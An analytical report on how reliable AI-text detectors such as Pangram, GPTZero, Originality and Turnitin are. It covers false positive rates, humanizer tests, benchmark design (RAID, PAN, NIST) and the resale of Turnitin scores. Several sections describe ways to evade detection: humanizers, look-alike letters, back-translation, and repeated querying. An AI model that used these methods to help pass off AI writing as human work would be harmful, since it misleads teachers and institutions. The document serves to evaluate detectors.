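A sample of 1,992 passages is too small to show whether a detector meets the strictest cap on false flags, 0.01%. A single false flag is a rate of 0.05%, five times the cap, and Pangram had one at the threshold chosen for that cap. Jabarian and Imas also chose the thresholds using the same passages on which they measured the errors. This makes every detector look somewhat better than it would on new texts, though probably not by much for Pangram, whose results hardly depended on the threshold.

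The policy cap is still a good idea for a university because it turns a vague preference for avoiding false accusations into a number that a detector either meets or doesn't. A university that subscribes to Turnitin could apply the cap too, by scoring its own essays from before ChatGPT and, if too many scored above 20%, ignoring any score below, say, 60%.

### False flags on human writing

The low false positive rates that Jabarian and Imas found have held up in later tests. As a safeguard, most of these tests used human writing from before ChatGPT, as Turnitin does. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested Pangram on 5,000 abstracts of research articles published in the journal PNAS between 2009 and 2018. Epoch AI used 495 passages by 99 established authors, divided equally among blogs,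 fiction and scientific writing. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) used 200 human-written texts from RAID, a public benchmark. The last column below gives the highest false positive rate still plausible at 95% confidence, calculated as for the tester with 20 essays.

| Test | Detector | Human texts | Flagged as AI | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas | Pangram | 1,992 | 0 | 0.15% |
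| Jabarian and Imas | GPTZero | 1,992 | about 14 | 1.1% |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | Pangram | 5,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | Pangram | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI | GPTZero | 495 | 0 | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI | Originality | 495 | 19 | 5.6% |
| Karr and colleagues | Pangram | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Karr and colleagues | GPTZero | 306 | 0 | 1.0% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| *Synthetic Sources* | GPTZero | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |

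The bounds are calculated as if the texts were independent, so they are too low for Epoch AI's passages, where each author contributed five. If each author counts once, the bound for a clean result rises from 0.6% to 3%.

This evidence on Pangram is strong, and stronger than anything outsiders have on Turnitin. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), a newer version, Pangram 4.1, produced no false positives and flagged 96.7% of the fully AI-written documents.

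However, Originality's results show that a false positive rate measured on one set of texts may not hold for another. It flagged almost none of the human passages in Jabarian and Imas's collection, half of which came from novels published before 2000. In Epoch AI's test, it flagged 16 of 165 passages of fiction, or about 10%. Originality may have changed its detector between the two tests, or it may handle old novels better than contemporary short stories. A school that knew only the first result could underestimate the risk of false positives in its creative writing classes.

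Most of the texts in the table are professional or published writing. The closest texts to coursework in the recent tests are probably the old admissions essays in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026). GPTZero and Pangram rarely labelled these essays "AI", but the false positive rate rose when the researchers also counted the label "mixed". Counting "mixed" and accepting low-confidence results raised GPTZero's rate about tenfold. So a school that investigates every essay labelled "mixed" can't rely on the low rates in the table.

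The gap is even larger for second-language writers. Jabarian and Imas, Epoch AI, and Karr and colleagues give no separate rates for them. MercoPress describes a study in which researchers ran 135,389 pairs of academic documents, before and after professional English editing, through 13 detectors. Some detectors gave the edited versions higher AI scores and others gave them lower ones. Professional editing might therefore make a non-native writer more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the university has bought.

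In its announcement of version 3.3, Pangram (2026) claims better results on English by second-language writers but reports a slight rise in false positives on human writing that has gone through Google Translate. It gives no rate for either. The rise could affect the same second-language writers, such as a student who drafts an essay in Spanish and translates it with software, and who may well have broken no rule.

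### AI-edited abstracts

Karr and colleagues tested how detectors score writing that people have improved with AI. They collected 642 English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013–2015 and 336 from 2023–2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produce three new versions of each: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite based on the abstract and the article, and a new abstract based on the article alone. They scored all the texts with Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero, again with a threshold of 0.5.

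| Text | Pangram flagged | GPTZero flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts, 2013–2015 | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstracts, 2023–2025 | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract, 2013–2015 | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Rewritten from the abstract, 2023–2025 | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| New abstract from the article, 2013–2015 | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| New abstract from the article, 2023–2025 | 97.3% | 85.1% |

The flags on recent originals may not be errors, because nobody knows how the researchers wrote those abstracts. By 2023 they could have used ChatGPT, and many probably did. Nakajima and Mizuno cite two estimates for 2024: language models had modified as many as 22% of papers in computer science by September, and they had a hand in no fewer than 13.5% of the year's biomedical abstracts. If the rates are similar in these four fields, a detector that made no mistakes could easily flag 15% of recent abstracts.

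The old abstracts also suggest that most of the flags were correct. Pangram flagged none of the 306 old abstracts, so its false positive rate on this kind of text is unlikely to be above 1%. At that rate, about three of the 50 recent abstracts it flagged would be false positives. The other 47 could be mistakes only if human academic writing had changed a lot in ten years. AI prose could have changed how people write, but the effect would have to be very large to explain that many flags.

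Karr and colleagues say they can't know whether people wrote all the recent original abstracts without AI. In an appendix, they nevertheless call the rates on these abstracts inconsistent with the companies' claims of false positive rates under 1%. That conclusion would follow only if people had written them all without AI. The two detectors that Davalos and Yin used flagged about 9% of 305 application essays from the summer of 2023, after ChatGPT's release, and there is also no way to tell from the scores how many of those applicants had used it.

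The differences between fields are harder to explain. Pangram flagged 2% of recent abstracts in chemistry, 10% in computer science, 24% in political science and 27% in theology. It would be surprising if theologians used AI more than computer scientists. Karr and colleagues suggest that detectors react to long words and academic vocabulary, because these were associated with higher scores. But they calculated this for originals and AI rewrites together, so it may only reflect Gemini's use of long words. Pangram also flagged none of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology, so the vocabulary of these fields can't be enough to cause a flag.

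The detector may also recognise AI writing more easily in some fields. After Gemini rewrote the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 92% of those in theology but only 70% in computer science. If researchers in both fields used AI equally often, Pangram would flag theology abstracts more often. This can't account for the whole difference in flag rates, but it means that comparing flag rates between departments is not the same as comparing how much they use AI.

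Karr and colleagues treat the abstracts that Gemini rewrote without seeing the article as a stand-in for permitted editing. On that view, an author who asks AI in good faith to polish a paragraph has a 38% to 80% chance of being flagged. However, the prompt asked Gemini to rewrite the abstract so that it sounded "better and more human-like", and to make at least some changes. That is much more than correcting grammar, and many universities would not allow it. Davalos and Yin found that asking Grammarly to "improve" an essay could change the result from 100% human to 100% AI, while its spelling and grammar corrections made only a marginal difference.

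A stricter threshold would prevent few of these authors from being flagged. Jabarian and Imas suggest that schools could set a low cap on false positives, so that the detector would be unlikely to flag work a student had only improved with a tool such as Grammarly. In Karr and colleagues' test, however, raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered the share of recent rewritten abstracts it flagged only from 85% to 80%, and GPTZero's share fell by about one percentage point. Most of these texts scored well above 0.6.

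Nakajima and Mizuno ran a similar experiment but had the opposite complaint. They had 23 versions of language models reduce PNAS abstracts to key points and write new abstracts from those points, then sent 400 rewrites by each version to Pangram 3.3.2. They counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labelled it fully human. Pangram missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. The newest models weren't consistently the hardest to detect. The miss rate also varied by subject, and was 45% in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences.

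In both studies, a model rewrote what a person had written. Karr and colleagues regard flags on such texts as a risk to honest authors, while Nakajima and Mizuno regard missing flags as failures, so no detector could satisfy both. The differences between models are more worrying for a school, because two students who did the same thing could face very different risks if one used GPT-5 and the other used Muse-Glimmer.

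The 23 versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude models because of Anthropic's requirements for using the models' output. Testers therefore depend on language model companies as well as detector companies, and a detector's results on Claude text may get less outside scrutiny than its results on text from other models.

### Two tests of humanizers

Jabarian and Imas also ran all their AI passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, at its default setting. Pangram still caught nearly everything, missing none of the humanized novel excerpts or résumés and at most 5% of any other group. Originality missed 2% to 21%, depending on the kind of text and the language model. GPTZero, which had done well on unaltered text, missed 26% to 77%.

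Karr and colleagues used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, and got very different results. Pangram missed 98.5% of the humanized AI versions based on the older abstracts and 96.6% of those based on the recent ones, and GPTZero missed 96% in both periods. Pangram had caught more than 80% of the same texts before they were humanized.

| | Jabarian and Imas | Karr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
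| Humanizer | StealthGPT, default setting | Undetectable AI, version 11 |
| Pangram version | May 2025 | 3.2, from early 2026 |
| Kind of text | Novels, news, blogs, reviews, résumés | Research abstracts |
| Average length before humanizing | About 77 to 1,040 words, by genre and model | About 180 words |
| Language models | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
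| Missed by Pangram | 0–5% | 97–98.5% |
| Missed by GPTZero | 26–77% | 96% |

Text length can't explain much of the difference. Jabarian and Imas's Amazon reviews were about 80 words long before humanizing, and Pangram caught at least 95% of them afterwards. The abstracts were more than twice as long.

Karr and colleagues used the newer version of Pangram, so an outdated detector doesn't explain their results either. Before their study appeared, Pangram announced that version 3.2 detected humanized text four times as well as version 3.1 in an internal test.

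The choice of humanizer probably matters, but going by Pangram's own figures, it shouldn't matter this much. In August 2025, the company published detection rates for 20 tools that humanize or paraphrase text. The rate for StealthGPT was 95.6%, which fits Jabarian and Imas's results well. Undetectable AI had the lowest rate, at 90.3%. Something else must have changed for that rate to fall below 4%. Undetectable AI's makers may have improved the tool since then, and they have a strong incentive to, because customers can claim their money back if a detector flags the humanized text.

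The kind of text is another likely factor, as detectors seem to have particular trouble with scientific writing. When Epoch AI asked language models to imitate the style of specific authors, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages but only 1% of the fiction. It missed 48% of the scientific passages by Gemini 3.1 Pro. Karr and colleagues used only research abstracts rewritten by a Gemini model, so they may have combined several conditions that Pangram handles badly.

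Nobody can separate these causes using the published results, because the two studies differ in all of them. Running both humanizers on both sets of texts, with one version of Pangram, would show how much each contributes.

Neither study shows that the humanized texts would be good enough to hand in. Karr and colleagues say they didn't check whether the meaning survived. In one of the StealthGPT examples that Jabarian and Imas print, the tool garbled a news story about a bill that failed in North Dakota's state senate. The new version blamed "a recent court loss", although the original story involved no court. A student who submitted an essay with mistakes like that might get past the detector and still fail. Undetectable AI is less likely to make such mistakes if it really is the more advanced tool, but there is no evidence either way.

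Karr and colleagues also humanized the original abstracts, which few testers do. Afterwards, Pangram flagged one of the 306 older abstracts, and GPTZero flagged four. In Shill and Nandi's experiments, paraphrasing human writing caused open detectors to flag up to 20% of it, so this humanizer seems much safer for honest students than an ordinary paraphrasing tool. Among the recent original abstracts, humanizing reduced the share Pangram flagged from 14.9% to 3.3%.

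This creates a bad incentive. An author who had Gemini rewrite an abstract, giving it only the abstract to work from, could cut the risk of being flagged from 38–80% to about 4% or less by also using Undetectable AI. Students who have followed the rules but fear a false accusation have a reason to use the same product as students who are cheating.

### Checking the newer versions

Pangram had replaced the version Karr and colleagues tested by the time their study appeared. It released version 3.3 in May 2026 and says the new version catches twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. The company hasn't said which humanizers or texts it used for the comparison.

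If version 3.3 caught twice as many texts as version 3.2, then version 3.2 caught at most half of that test set, because no detector can catch more than 100%. Likewise, version 3.1 caught at most a quarter of the set on which version 3.2 did four times as well. These limits are hard to reconcile with the rates above 90% that Pangram had published in August 2025, unless the newer test sets were much more difficult. They may well have been, if the company collected examples that its earlier versions had missed. If version 3.3 only doubled the detection rates that Karr and colleagues measured, it would still miss more than 90% of the humanized abstracts.

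The best outside evidence on a later version is more favourable. In *IdeaLens*, Pangram 4 flagged 78.5% of 200 humanized documents. But these were not the abstracts that Karr and colleagues used, so easier texts or a weaker humanizer could explain part of the improvement. Checking this would require submitting the humanized abstracts from the earlier study to the current version of Pangram. It would also require running the same abstracts through the current version of Undetectable AI, because its makers have had time to adapt too.

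The company could do this itself, but that would be another internal test. An outsider needs new access each time, and old versions don't stay available for comparison. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 on September 30, 2026, shortly after Nakajima and Mizuno finished their queries, so nobody can now repeat their test on the same detector.

This dependence on the company is only a small obstacle at present. Karr and colleagues produced 1,926 AI versions of their abstracts, and rescoring all the humanized ones would cost roughly $220 at the price The Decoder gives for automated queries. But if Pangram stopped selling access to testers, or declined as Turnitin did in 2024, testers could not rescore them at any price.

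## Tests on held-out texts the developer has not seen

A company that does not let outsiders query its detector could still enter it in a test designed by someone else. Such a test is useful only if its texts are held out, meaning that the developer has neither seen them nor tuned the detector to them.

A program that only stored its training texts and their labels would classify all of those texts correctly but be useless on new ones. Real detectors have a milder form of this problem when they rely on patterns that hold only in their training texts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes an example from a contest in telling AI reasoning from human reasoning. Clues specific to particular language models separated the two kinds of text strongly in training but never appeared in texts from new subject areas. The team therefore limited its detector of AI-written prose to 44 general measures,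 such as variety of vocabulary, that are meaningful in any genre.

Public test texts rarely stay unseen for long. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *RAID*, released more than six million texts for testing detectors. In Penn Engineering's *Detecting Machine-Generated Text*, Liam Dugan reports that the company behind Originality was soon using the collection to find hidden weaknesses in its detector and improve it. This probably made the detector better, but RAID can no longer show how well it handles problems its developers haven't seen. A similar doubt applies to the clean results of Pangram and GPTZero in *Synthetic Sources*, which took its human-written texts from RAID. GPTZero has run its detector on RAID and publishes the results.

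Outsiders can't always tell whether a leak has happened. *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025), by a team in a contest based on RAID, lists RAID's test texts among the data the team used "for training and validation". RAID publishes those texts without labels, so the team can't have trained on them in the ordinary way, but it is unclear how the team did use them.

### Tuning to a hidden test set

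Secret labels don't solve the problem if a developer can submit as often as it likes. Suppose it has 100 versions of a detector, each of which would flag 2% of human-written essays in the long run. On a hidden set of 1,000 human-written essays, each version should produce about 20 false flags, but the luckiest of the 100 will typically produce only about 10. The developer can truthfully publish a measured rate of 1%, and the detector will then flag 2% of honest students. With 10 versions, the best result would typically be 1.4%, and with 1,000 versions, 0.7%. (This assumes that the versions make independent errors. Real versions of one detector share many errors, so the effect is smaller.)

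A developer can score higher by combining the results of many submissions. Suppose a developer with no detector repeatedly labels the same 1,000 texts by flipping coins and submits each set of labels for scoring. If fewer than half the labels in a set are right, the developer reverses them all. The resulting sets beat chance on these texts by an average of 1.3 percentage points. A majority vote among them would classify about 60% of the texts correctly after 100 submissions and about 69% after 400, but the developer would still be right only half the time on new texts.

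A student who rewords an essay until it passes a detector is doing much the same thing as a developer who adjusts a detector until it scores well on a fixed set of texts.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to reuse held-out data safely in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). Their method, Thresholdout, puts a filter between the developer and the held-out texts:

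1. The organiser calculates a version's score on the training texts and on the held-out texts.
2. If the two scores are close, the organiser returns the training score, which the developer could have calculated anyway.
3. If they are far apart, the organiser returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the organiser stops answering.

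The developer learns little about the held-out texts unless a version has fitted the training texts too closely, and even then the noise makes the result less precise. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of these versions that the method can handle grows with the square of the number of held-out texts. To test a commercial detector this way, the organiser would also need the company's secret training texts, although a shared practice set might work instead.

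*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for public leaderboards. The board shows a team's best score so far and changes it only if a new submission beats it by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, the coin-flipper's score would probably change only once or twice in 100 submissions, which leaves almost nothing to combine. Blum and Hardt proved guarantees for the rule and found that it worked well on real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, the machine-learning competition website.

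This protection hides small but genuine improvements from teams, and a team can weaken it by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test texts needed is roughly proportional to the number of accounts and to the inverse cube of the permitted error. Ten accounts need about ten times as many texts as one, and halving the permitted error requires about eight times as many.

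### Three ways to divide the work

RAID tests closed detectors by sending the texts to the developer. PAN, a long-running series of workshops on text forensics, has the developer send its software to the organisers instead. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, sent texts to developers in its pilot and has announced that it will have them send in their software next.

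| Test | Who has the test texts | Who runs the detector | What becomes public | Commercial detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | Anyone, without labels | The developer | The texts and each detector's results | GPTZero, Originality, Winston, ZeroGPT |
| PAN 2025 | The organisers | The organisers | Error rates by team; practice texts on request | None of the well-known products |
| NIST pilot | NIST and the entrants, without labels | The developer | Results under anonymous team codes | At least four industry teams, unnamed |
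| NIST 2026 (planned) | NIST | NIST | A report that names the teams | Not yet known |

### RAID

To build the RAID benchmark, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues started with about 15,000 human-written texts of eight kinds, including news, recipes, poems and Reddit posts. They used eleven language models to generate counterparts from the titles, with up to four word-selection settings per model. They then made eleven altered copies of every text, for example by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, or replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. They withheld the labels for a tenth of the collection. A developer downloads those texts, runs its detector on them and submits the scores, which the organisers compare with the hidden labels.

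This kind of test lets a company keep its detector private, but outsiders have to trust the company because they can't check that the detector behind the scores is the one on sale. Developers could also work out many of the hidden labels by using a search engine to find human-written texts, such as those from Wikipedia and Reddit. The leaderboard lists detectors trained on RAID separately, but it relies on developers to disclose that training.

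In the original study, the researchers ran 12 detectors themselves, four of them commercial. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 5% of human-written texts. The table gives the detection rates for two of the commercial products and for Binoculars, the best-performing open detector.

| AI-written texts | Originality | GPTZero | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, unaltered | 98.2% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
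| GPT-4, unaltered | 89.9% | 97.1% | 91.9% |
| MPT, unaltered | 58.1% | 24.8% | 45.2% |
| All 11 models, unaltered | 85.0% | 66.5% | 79.6% |
| All 11 models, paraphrased | 96.7% | 64.0% | 80.3% |
| All 11 models, synonyms | 96.5% | 61.0% | 43.5% |
| All 11 models, look-alike letters | 9.3% | 66.2% | 37.7% |

MPT is an open model, and the version in the table had no training for conversation, so few students would use it to write an essay. Its results are more useful as a warning that detectors may miss text from unfamiliar models. Nobody outside GPTZero knows exactly what the company trained its detector on, but it was probably trained on far more text like GPT-4's, since it found 97% of GPT-4's texts and 25% of MPT's. Detection also depended on the model's settings, and discouraging a model from repeating words lowered it by up to 38 percentage points.

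The look-alike letters nearly defeated Originality and had almost no effect on GPTZero. This weakness is easy to fix by converting the letters back before scoring, and Originality's developer may have done so after studying RAID. Dugan and colleagues conclude that an evader can't easily choose the right alteration without knowing which kind of detector will score the text.

A threshold that allows 5% false positives is far too lenient for a school. In the earlier example of 10,000 essays, it would produce 450 false flags. Because the researchers fixed that rate in advance, their main results can't confirm a company's claim of a lower one. But they found that ZeroGPT's false positive rate never fell below 16.9% at any threshold they tried, and Originality's never fell below 0.62%. They oppose any use of detectors to discipline people until better standards of evaluation are widespread.

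Scores rose sharply once developers could prepare for the test. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (Dugan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest in which nine teams entered 23 detectors and could train on texts from every model and of every kind in the test. Several detectors caught more than 99% of the AI-written texts, again with 5% false positives. The best ready-made detector in the original study had managed 85% on unaltered text. This suggests that much of the difficulty had come from unfamiliar models and settings. A score of 99% on RAID is therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would handle a model released next month. Dugan, Hwang and colleagues had predicted that developers would specialise in the conditions RAID covers, even without training on its texts, and planned regular new versions to counter this.

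### PAN and TIRA

At PAN, a team packages its detector with everything it needs to run and uploads it to a platform called TIRA. The organisers run the package on hidden texts and report the results. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) count more than 1,100 such submissions since 2012 in *Overview of PAN 2026*. This is a sealed test, in which a third party runs the detector and neither the detector nor the texts need to become public. For a new contest on watermarks, TIRA also runs the software in an environment that keeps no data between steps, so a watermarking program can't store a record of which texts to recognise later.

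*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest in detecting AI text, which 24 teams entered. The human-written texts came mainly from 19th-century novels, volunteers' essays about their neighbourhoods and American news articles from 2021. Fourteen language models wrote counterparts from summaries, often with instructions to imitate the original style. The organisers kept texts by OpenAI's o1 models out of the practice data and added several kinds of unannounced alteration.

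| Detector | False positive rate | Share of AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| Macko (first place) | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Valdez-Valenzuela (second place) | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| Simple word-frequency classifier | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| Binoculars, as set up by the organisers | 26.3% | 17.3% |
| Huang and colleagues (21st place) | 100% | 0% |

These figures are averages over the groups of test texts. The method may partly explain Macko's impressive result. Macko replaced letters with look-alikes in some of the training texts, then chose the version of the detector that did best on samples from 18 other collections. Choosing by performance on unfamiliar texts is a sensible way to avoid tuning a detector too closely to one contest.

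The last row shows a flaw in the ranking. Huang and colleagues' detector flagged every text, including all the human-written ones, yet finished ahead of three other teams. The organisers ranked entries by the average of five measures and reported false positives only for reference. Most of the test texts were AI-written, so a detector that flagged everything still scored well on some of those measures. The task page for the next contest, PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, lists both false-positive and false-negative rates among the evaluation measures.

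The detectors had little difficulty identifying the o1 texts, although the organisers had found o1 hard to detect in earlier work. The organisers suggest that practice texts from GPT-4.5 may have helped, or that 300 test texts were too few. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* had also told entrants to expect texts from the same domain as the practice data. The contest is therefore only weak evidence that detectors can identify text from new models.

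Some alterations worked much better than others. Macko's detector missed 42% of the texts that the organisers had run through Krishna and colleagues' paraphraser, but the paraphraser often produced strings of punctuation or random fragments that no teacher would accept. When a model was asked to write like a seven-year-old, most of its texts got past most detectors, though not past Macko's. The ten best detectors were more vulnerable than the rest to these two alterations and to unusual word order. The organisers take this as a sign that those ten had adapted too closely to the practice data.

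The organisers also invited other teams to produce text that would evade the detectors. Five teams did, using summaries of 22 human-written texts. The most successful translated AI text into another language and back, and the detectors missed an average of 61% to 63% of it. The detectors also wrongly flagged an average of 15% of the 22 human originals. The organisers attribute this entirely to two texts, an extract from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models, but two texts out of 22 can account for at most 9 percentage points, and at least one detector flagged all 22.

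A second contest that year, closer to what schools face, asked 21 teams to sort texts, including student essays, into six categories, such as "human-written, then machine-polished" and "machine-written, then human-edited". The best team scored 0.65 on F1, which counts both missed and wrongly assigned texts and equals 1 for a perfect result. Even the best detector was therefore far from reliable at telling permitted polishing from cheating.

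In PAN's 2026 contest to tell AI text from human text, the runner-up averaged 0.974 over five measures, compared with 0.929 for the 2025 runner-up. The texts were different, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean that detectors improved. PAN has shown that sealed testing works on a large scale, but Turnitin, GPTZero and Pangram don't appear on its 2025 leaderboard.

### NIST's generators and detectors

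Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, describe a contest with two sides:

1. NIST gave the generator teams a set of topics, with about 25 news articles on each, and their systems wrote summaries of up to 250 words.
2. NIST mixed these with summaries by people and by its own baseline systems, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
3. The detector teams received the mixture without labels, ran their own detectors and returned a score for each summary.
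4. NIST posted the results on a live leaderboard, and both sides could improve their systems before the next round.

Detector teams competed in three rounds, with 104, 530 and 1,683 summaries. Their results varied enormously. In the last round, one entry perfectly separated several generators' summaries from human ones. Another had an AUROC of 0.008 on one generator, which means it nearly always rated that generator's summaries as more human than the real human ones. Iyer and colleagues focus on measures such as AUROC and don't report false positive and detection rates at a threshold a school might use.

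Scores generally rose from round to round. Iyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the detectors improved, but there are other possible explanations. Only six of the original 11 teams took part in the last round, and the weaker ones may have dropped out. Later rounds also reused texts from earlier ones, so by the last round teams had already received scores on 270 of the AI summaries and, it seems, on 100 of the 180 human ones.

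One team submitted 92 entries in the last round alone. If each had a true false positive rate of 5% and made independent errors, there would be an 83% chance that at least one flagged three or fewer of the 180 human summaries, giving it a measured false positive rate below 2%.

One team's results are more convincing because it entered only once per round and couldn't pick its luckiest attempt. NIST identifies the team only as an industry team with the code b3cd9. Its AUROC on GPT-4's summaries rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third. Its average squared error on the human summaries was so small that at most four of the 180 can have scored above 0.5. This may be the best result for a commercial detector in any of these tests, but a university can't use this result because nobody outside the contest knows whose product it was.

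The published rules for the next contest are much stricter (NIST, 2026). Teams must submit their detectors, and NIST will run them on its own servers, normally with no network connection. Entrants won't see the test texts, which NIST may never release. NIST will also limit the number of submissions, which it evidently didn't do to any useful extent in the pilot, and publish a report that names the teams.

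Some of the rules could discourage companies from entering. An entrant must describe its training data and supply the files used to build its software. NIST would name a company that did badly, but a company that did well couldn't advertise its ranking. The rules also permit only models of US origin. If that applies to detectors as well as generators, it would exclude Macko's winning entry at PAN, which is built on the Chinese model Qwen.

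There are no results yet. The schedule on NIST's *GenAI* page lists a trial run in September and October 2026 but no dates for the main phases. In October, NIST was still saying that submissions for the trial would open soon.

### Evaders who react to the detector

RAID alters its texts on the assumption that an evader has "exactly one query and no knowledge of the detector". Every detector gets the same altered texts, regardless of its output. PAN's organisers also prepared their alterations in advance. These tests can show how well a detector handles an essay that a student has run through a paraphraser once, but not one that a student keeps changing in response to the detector's score.

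Cheng and colleagues' adversarial paraphrasing cut the MAGE classifier's detection rate to 4.5%, compared with 61.6% for plain paraphrases. A tester using a fixed set of paraphrases would have reported something like the higher figure. A high detection rate on fixed alterations is therefore best treated as an upper limit on how well the detector would do against a capable evader with access to it. A low rate is more conclusive, because it shows that text can evade the detector without feedback from it.

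The teams that tried to fool PAN's detectors could invent their own methods, but they submitted finished texts and learned the results only afterwards. They could learn from one year's results before the next, but they got this feedback only once a year. In 2024, the better detectors consistently caught the teams' texts, while in 2025 several sets of texts fooled the detectors more often than not.

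NIST's design comes closer to a real contest between evader and detector. After each submission, the generator teams could see how well NIST's baseline detector recognised their summaries. They could then tune their systems to evade that detector, hoping the changes would also work against the competitors' detectors. Between rounds, they could also learn from the competitors' results.

Even so, the design only partly overcomes the limit. Generator teams had two rounds, and three of the six left after the first. By the time the other three had adapted to the detectors, the detector teams had revised them. The pilot also did not reproduce the position of a student with 20 queries, who gets 20 immediate answers about one essay from the same detector that will judge it. It more closely imitated a student who has no access to the school's detector and must practise on something else. Most students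 are in that position with a detector such as Turnitin's, but makers of humanizers and people who buy access from a reseller are not.

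## What happened when access was restricted, resold or required by law

When Turnitin (2023) launched its detector, it told universities that only instructors and administrators would see the AI scores. It still applies that rule. One of its two integrations with Microsoft Teams has only a student view, so Turnitin left AI detection out of it.

Turnitin's current guide doesn't explain why students can't see their scores. The most likely reason is that students could use them to evade detection, since the company also refuses to name the humanizers it can detect. Another possible reason is that students would misread the scores. In *AI Detection Report*, a discussion on Turnitin's user forum, Emma Duke-Williams wrote that many students already misunderstand the similarity score, which gives the share of an essay that matches other documents, and that the AI score is even harder to explain.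 She herself wrongly described the AI score as the probability that AI wrote the text. Turnitin defines it as the percentage of sentences that the detector labels as AI. Her institution hadn't turned the detector on, but if staff can confuse that percentage with a probability, hiding the score from students won't prevent misreadings.

The discussion began when a teacher complained that many students asked for their AI score every time they submitted work, which took up a lot of time. The rule hadn't stopped these students from querying the detector, because the teacher was giving them the scores. Another user asked Turnitin to let each institution choose whether students see the scores, and a separate request on Turnitin's forum asks for a setting that individual instructors could control. In its reply, Turnitin directed the teacher to a month-long public Q&A and gave no reason for the rule.

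Teachers may also share the whole report with the student, and Turnitin's *Why can't I see the AI writing detection report?* explains how to download it. Turnitin lets the teacher decide when to share it. A student who gets the report before the final deadline has in effect queried the detector, and can see which sentences to reword. After the deadline, the student can still see the detector's result but can no longer change the essay.

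Regent College London's *Using Turnitin to submit assessments* describes a stricter arrangement. Students may submit up to three drafts to check their references, but they don't see the AI score, and the college may treat a fourth draft as possible misconduct. Even if the college showed the scores, an evader with three independent tries would have only a 14% chance of getting past a detector that flags 95% of reworded essays, compared with 64% for 20 tries.

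### Buying a score

Students can also pay for a score. In a June 2026 article in Times Higher Education, Benjamin Luke Moorhouse and James Mian Jia, who teach at the City University of Hong Kong, describe sellers on popular shopping sites who charge a few dollars for a score from the same institution-only tool that the student's university uses. Moorhouse and Jia don't name the tool. Sellers offer single reports, bulk purchases and monthly subscriptions, and many charge more when final essays are due.

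Some students submit the same assignment several times and edit it until the score looks safe. They may know what score to aim for, because some universities set a threshold for disciplinary action. If the reports are genuine, these students are getting repeated scores from the same detector that will check their final essay, which Turnitin's rule should prevent.

The evidence is what two instructors saw on shopping sites, read in buyers' comments and heard from students and colleagues. They believe such sales are becoming common but acknowledge that the size of the market is hard to know. They also don't know how the sellers get access. They don't describe comparing a bought report with a university's own report on the same essay, so some sellers could be making up numbers or using a cheaper detector.

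At least some sellers seem to have access to the real system. Sellers promise to keep drafts out of the database that universities search for copied text, but some buyers complained in comments that the tool had stored their drafts and that this had led to plagiarism accusations. That could hardly happen if the seller had never submitted the drafts. However, the complaints are evidence only of access to the plagiarism check, and Turnitin requires an additional licence for AI detection.

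An earlier report partly supports this account. In May 2023, The PIE News, which covers international education, found adverts for Turnitin checks on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, starting at eight yuan, or about 92p. According to Taobao, customers had used the four most popular services over 10,000 times. Many sellers said they could also check for AI. Thomas Lancaster, an expert on contract cheating at Imperial College London, thought the sellers seemed to be using the account of someone in the UK, but said it was difficult to know. He also thought the adverts focused more on detecting copied text than AI text.

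Turnitin replied that the sellers couldn't accurately do what they claimed, and that only users with an active, approved licence could find out whether it would flag a paper. Lancaster's explanation is still possible, because a licence holder could be supplying the results.

Other offers may be fraudulent. A list of reported scams published by the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, includes an email offering a "Turnitin Teacher account" with AI detection for $49.99 a year. In Times Higher Education's *We'll write for you, plagiarism-free*, a Turnitin spokeswoman complains that people use the company's name for products it neither creates nor hosts. People do advertise and buy these reports, but it's unclear how many of them are real.

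A resale market helps evaders much more than testers. At the 2023 price, 20 checks would cost about £18, and the 300 that a tester needs to confirm a false positive rate below 1% would cost about £276. A tester could afford that but couldn't trust the results, since a few invented scores would distort such a low rate. The tester would also have to give essays to an unknown seller. An evader takes similar risks, but with only one essay.

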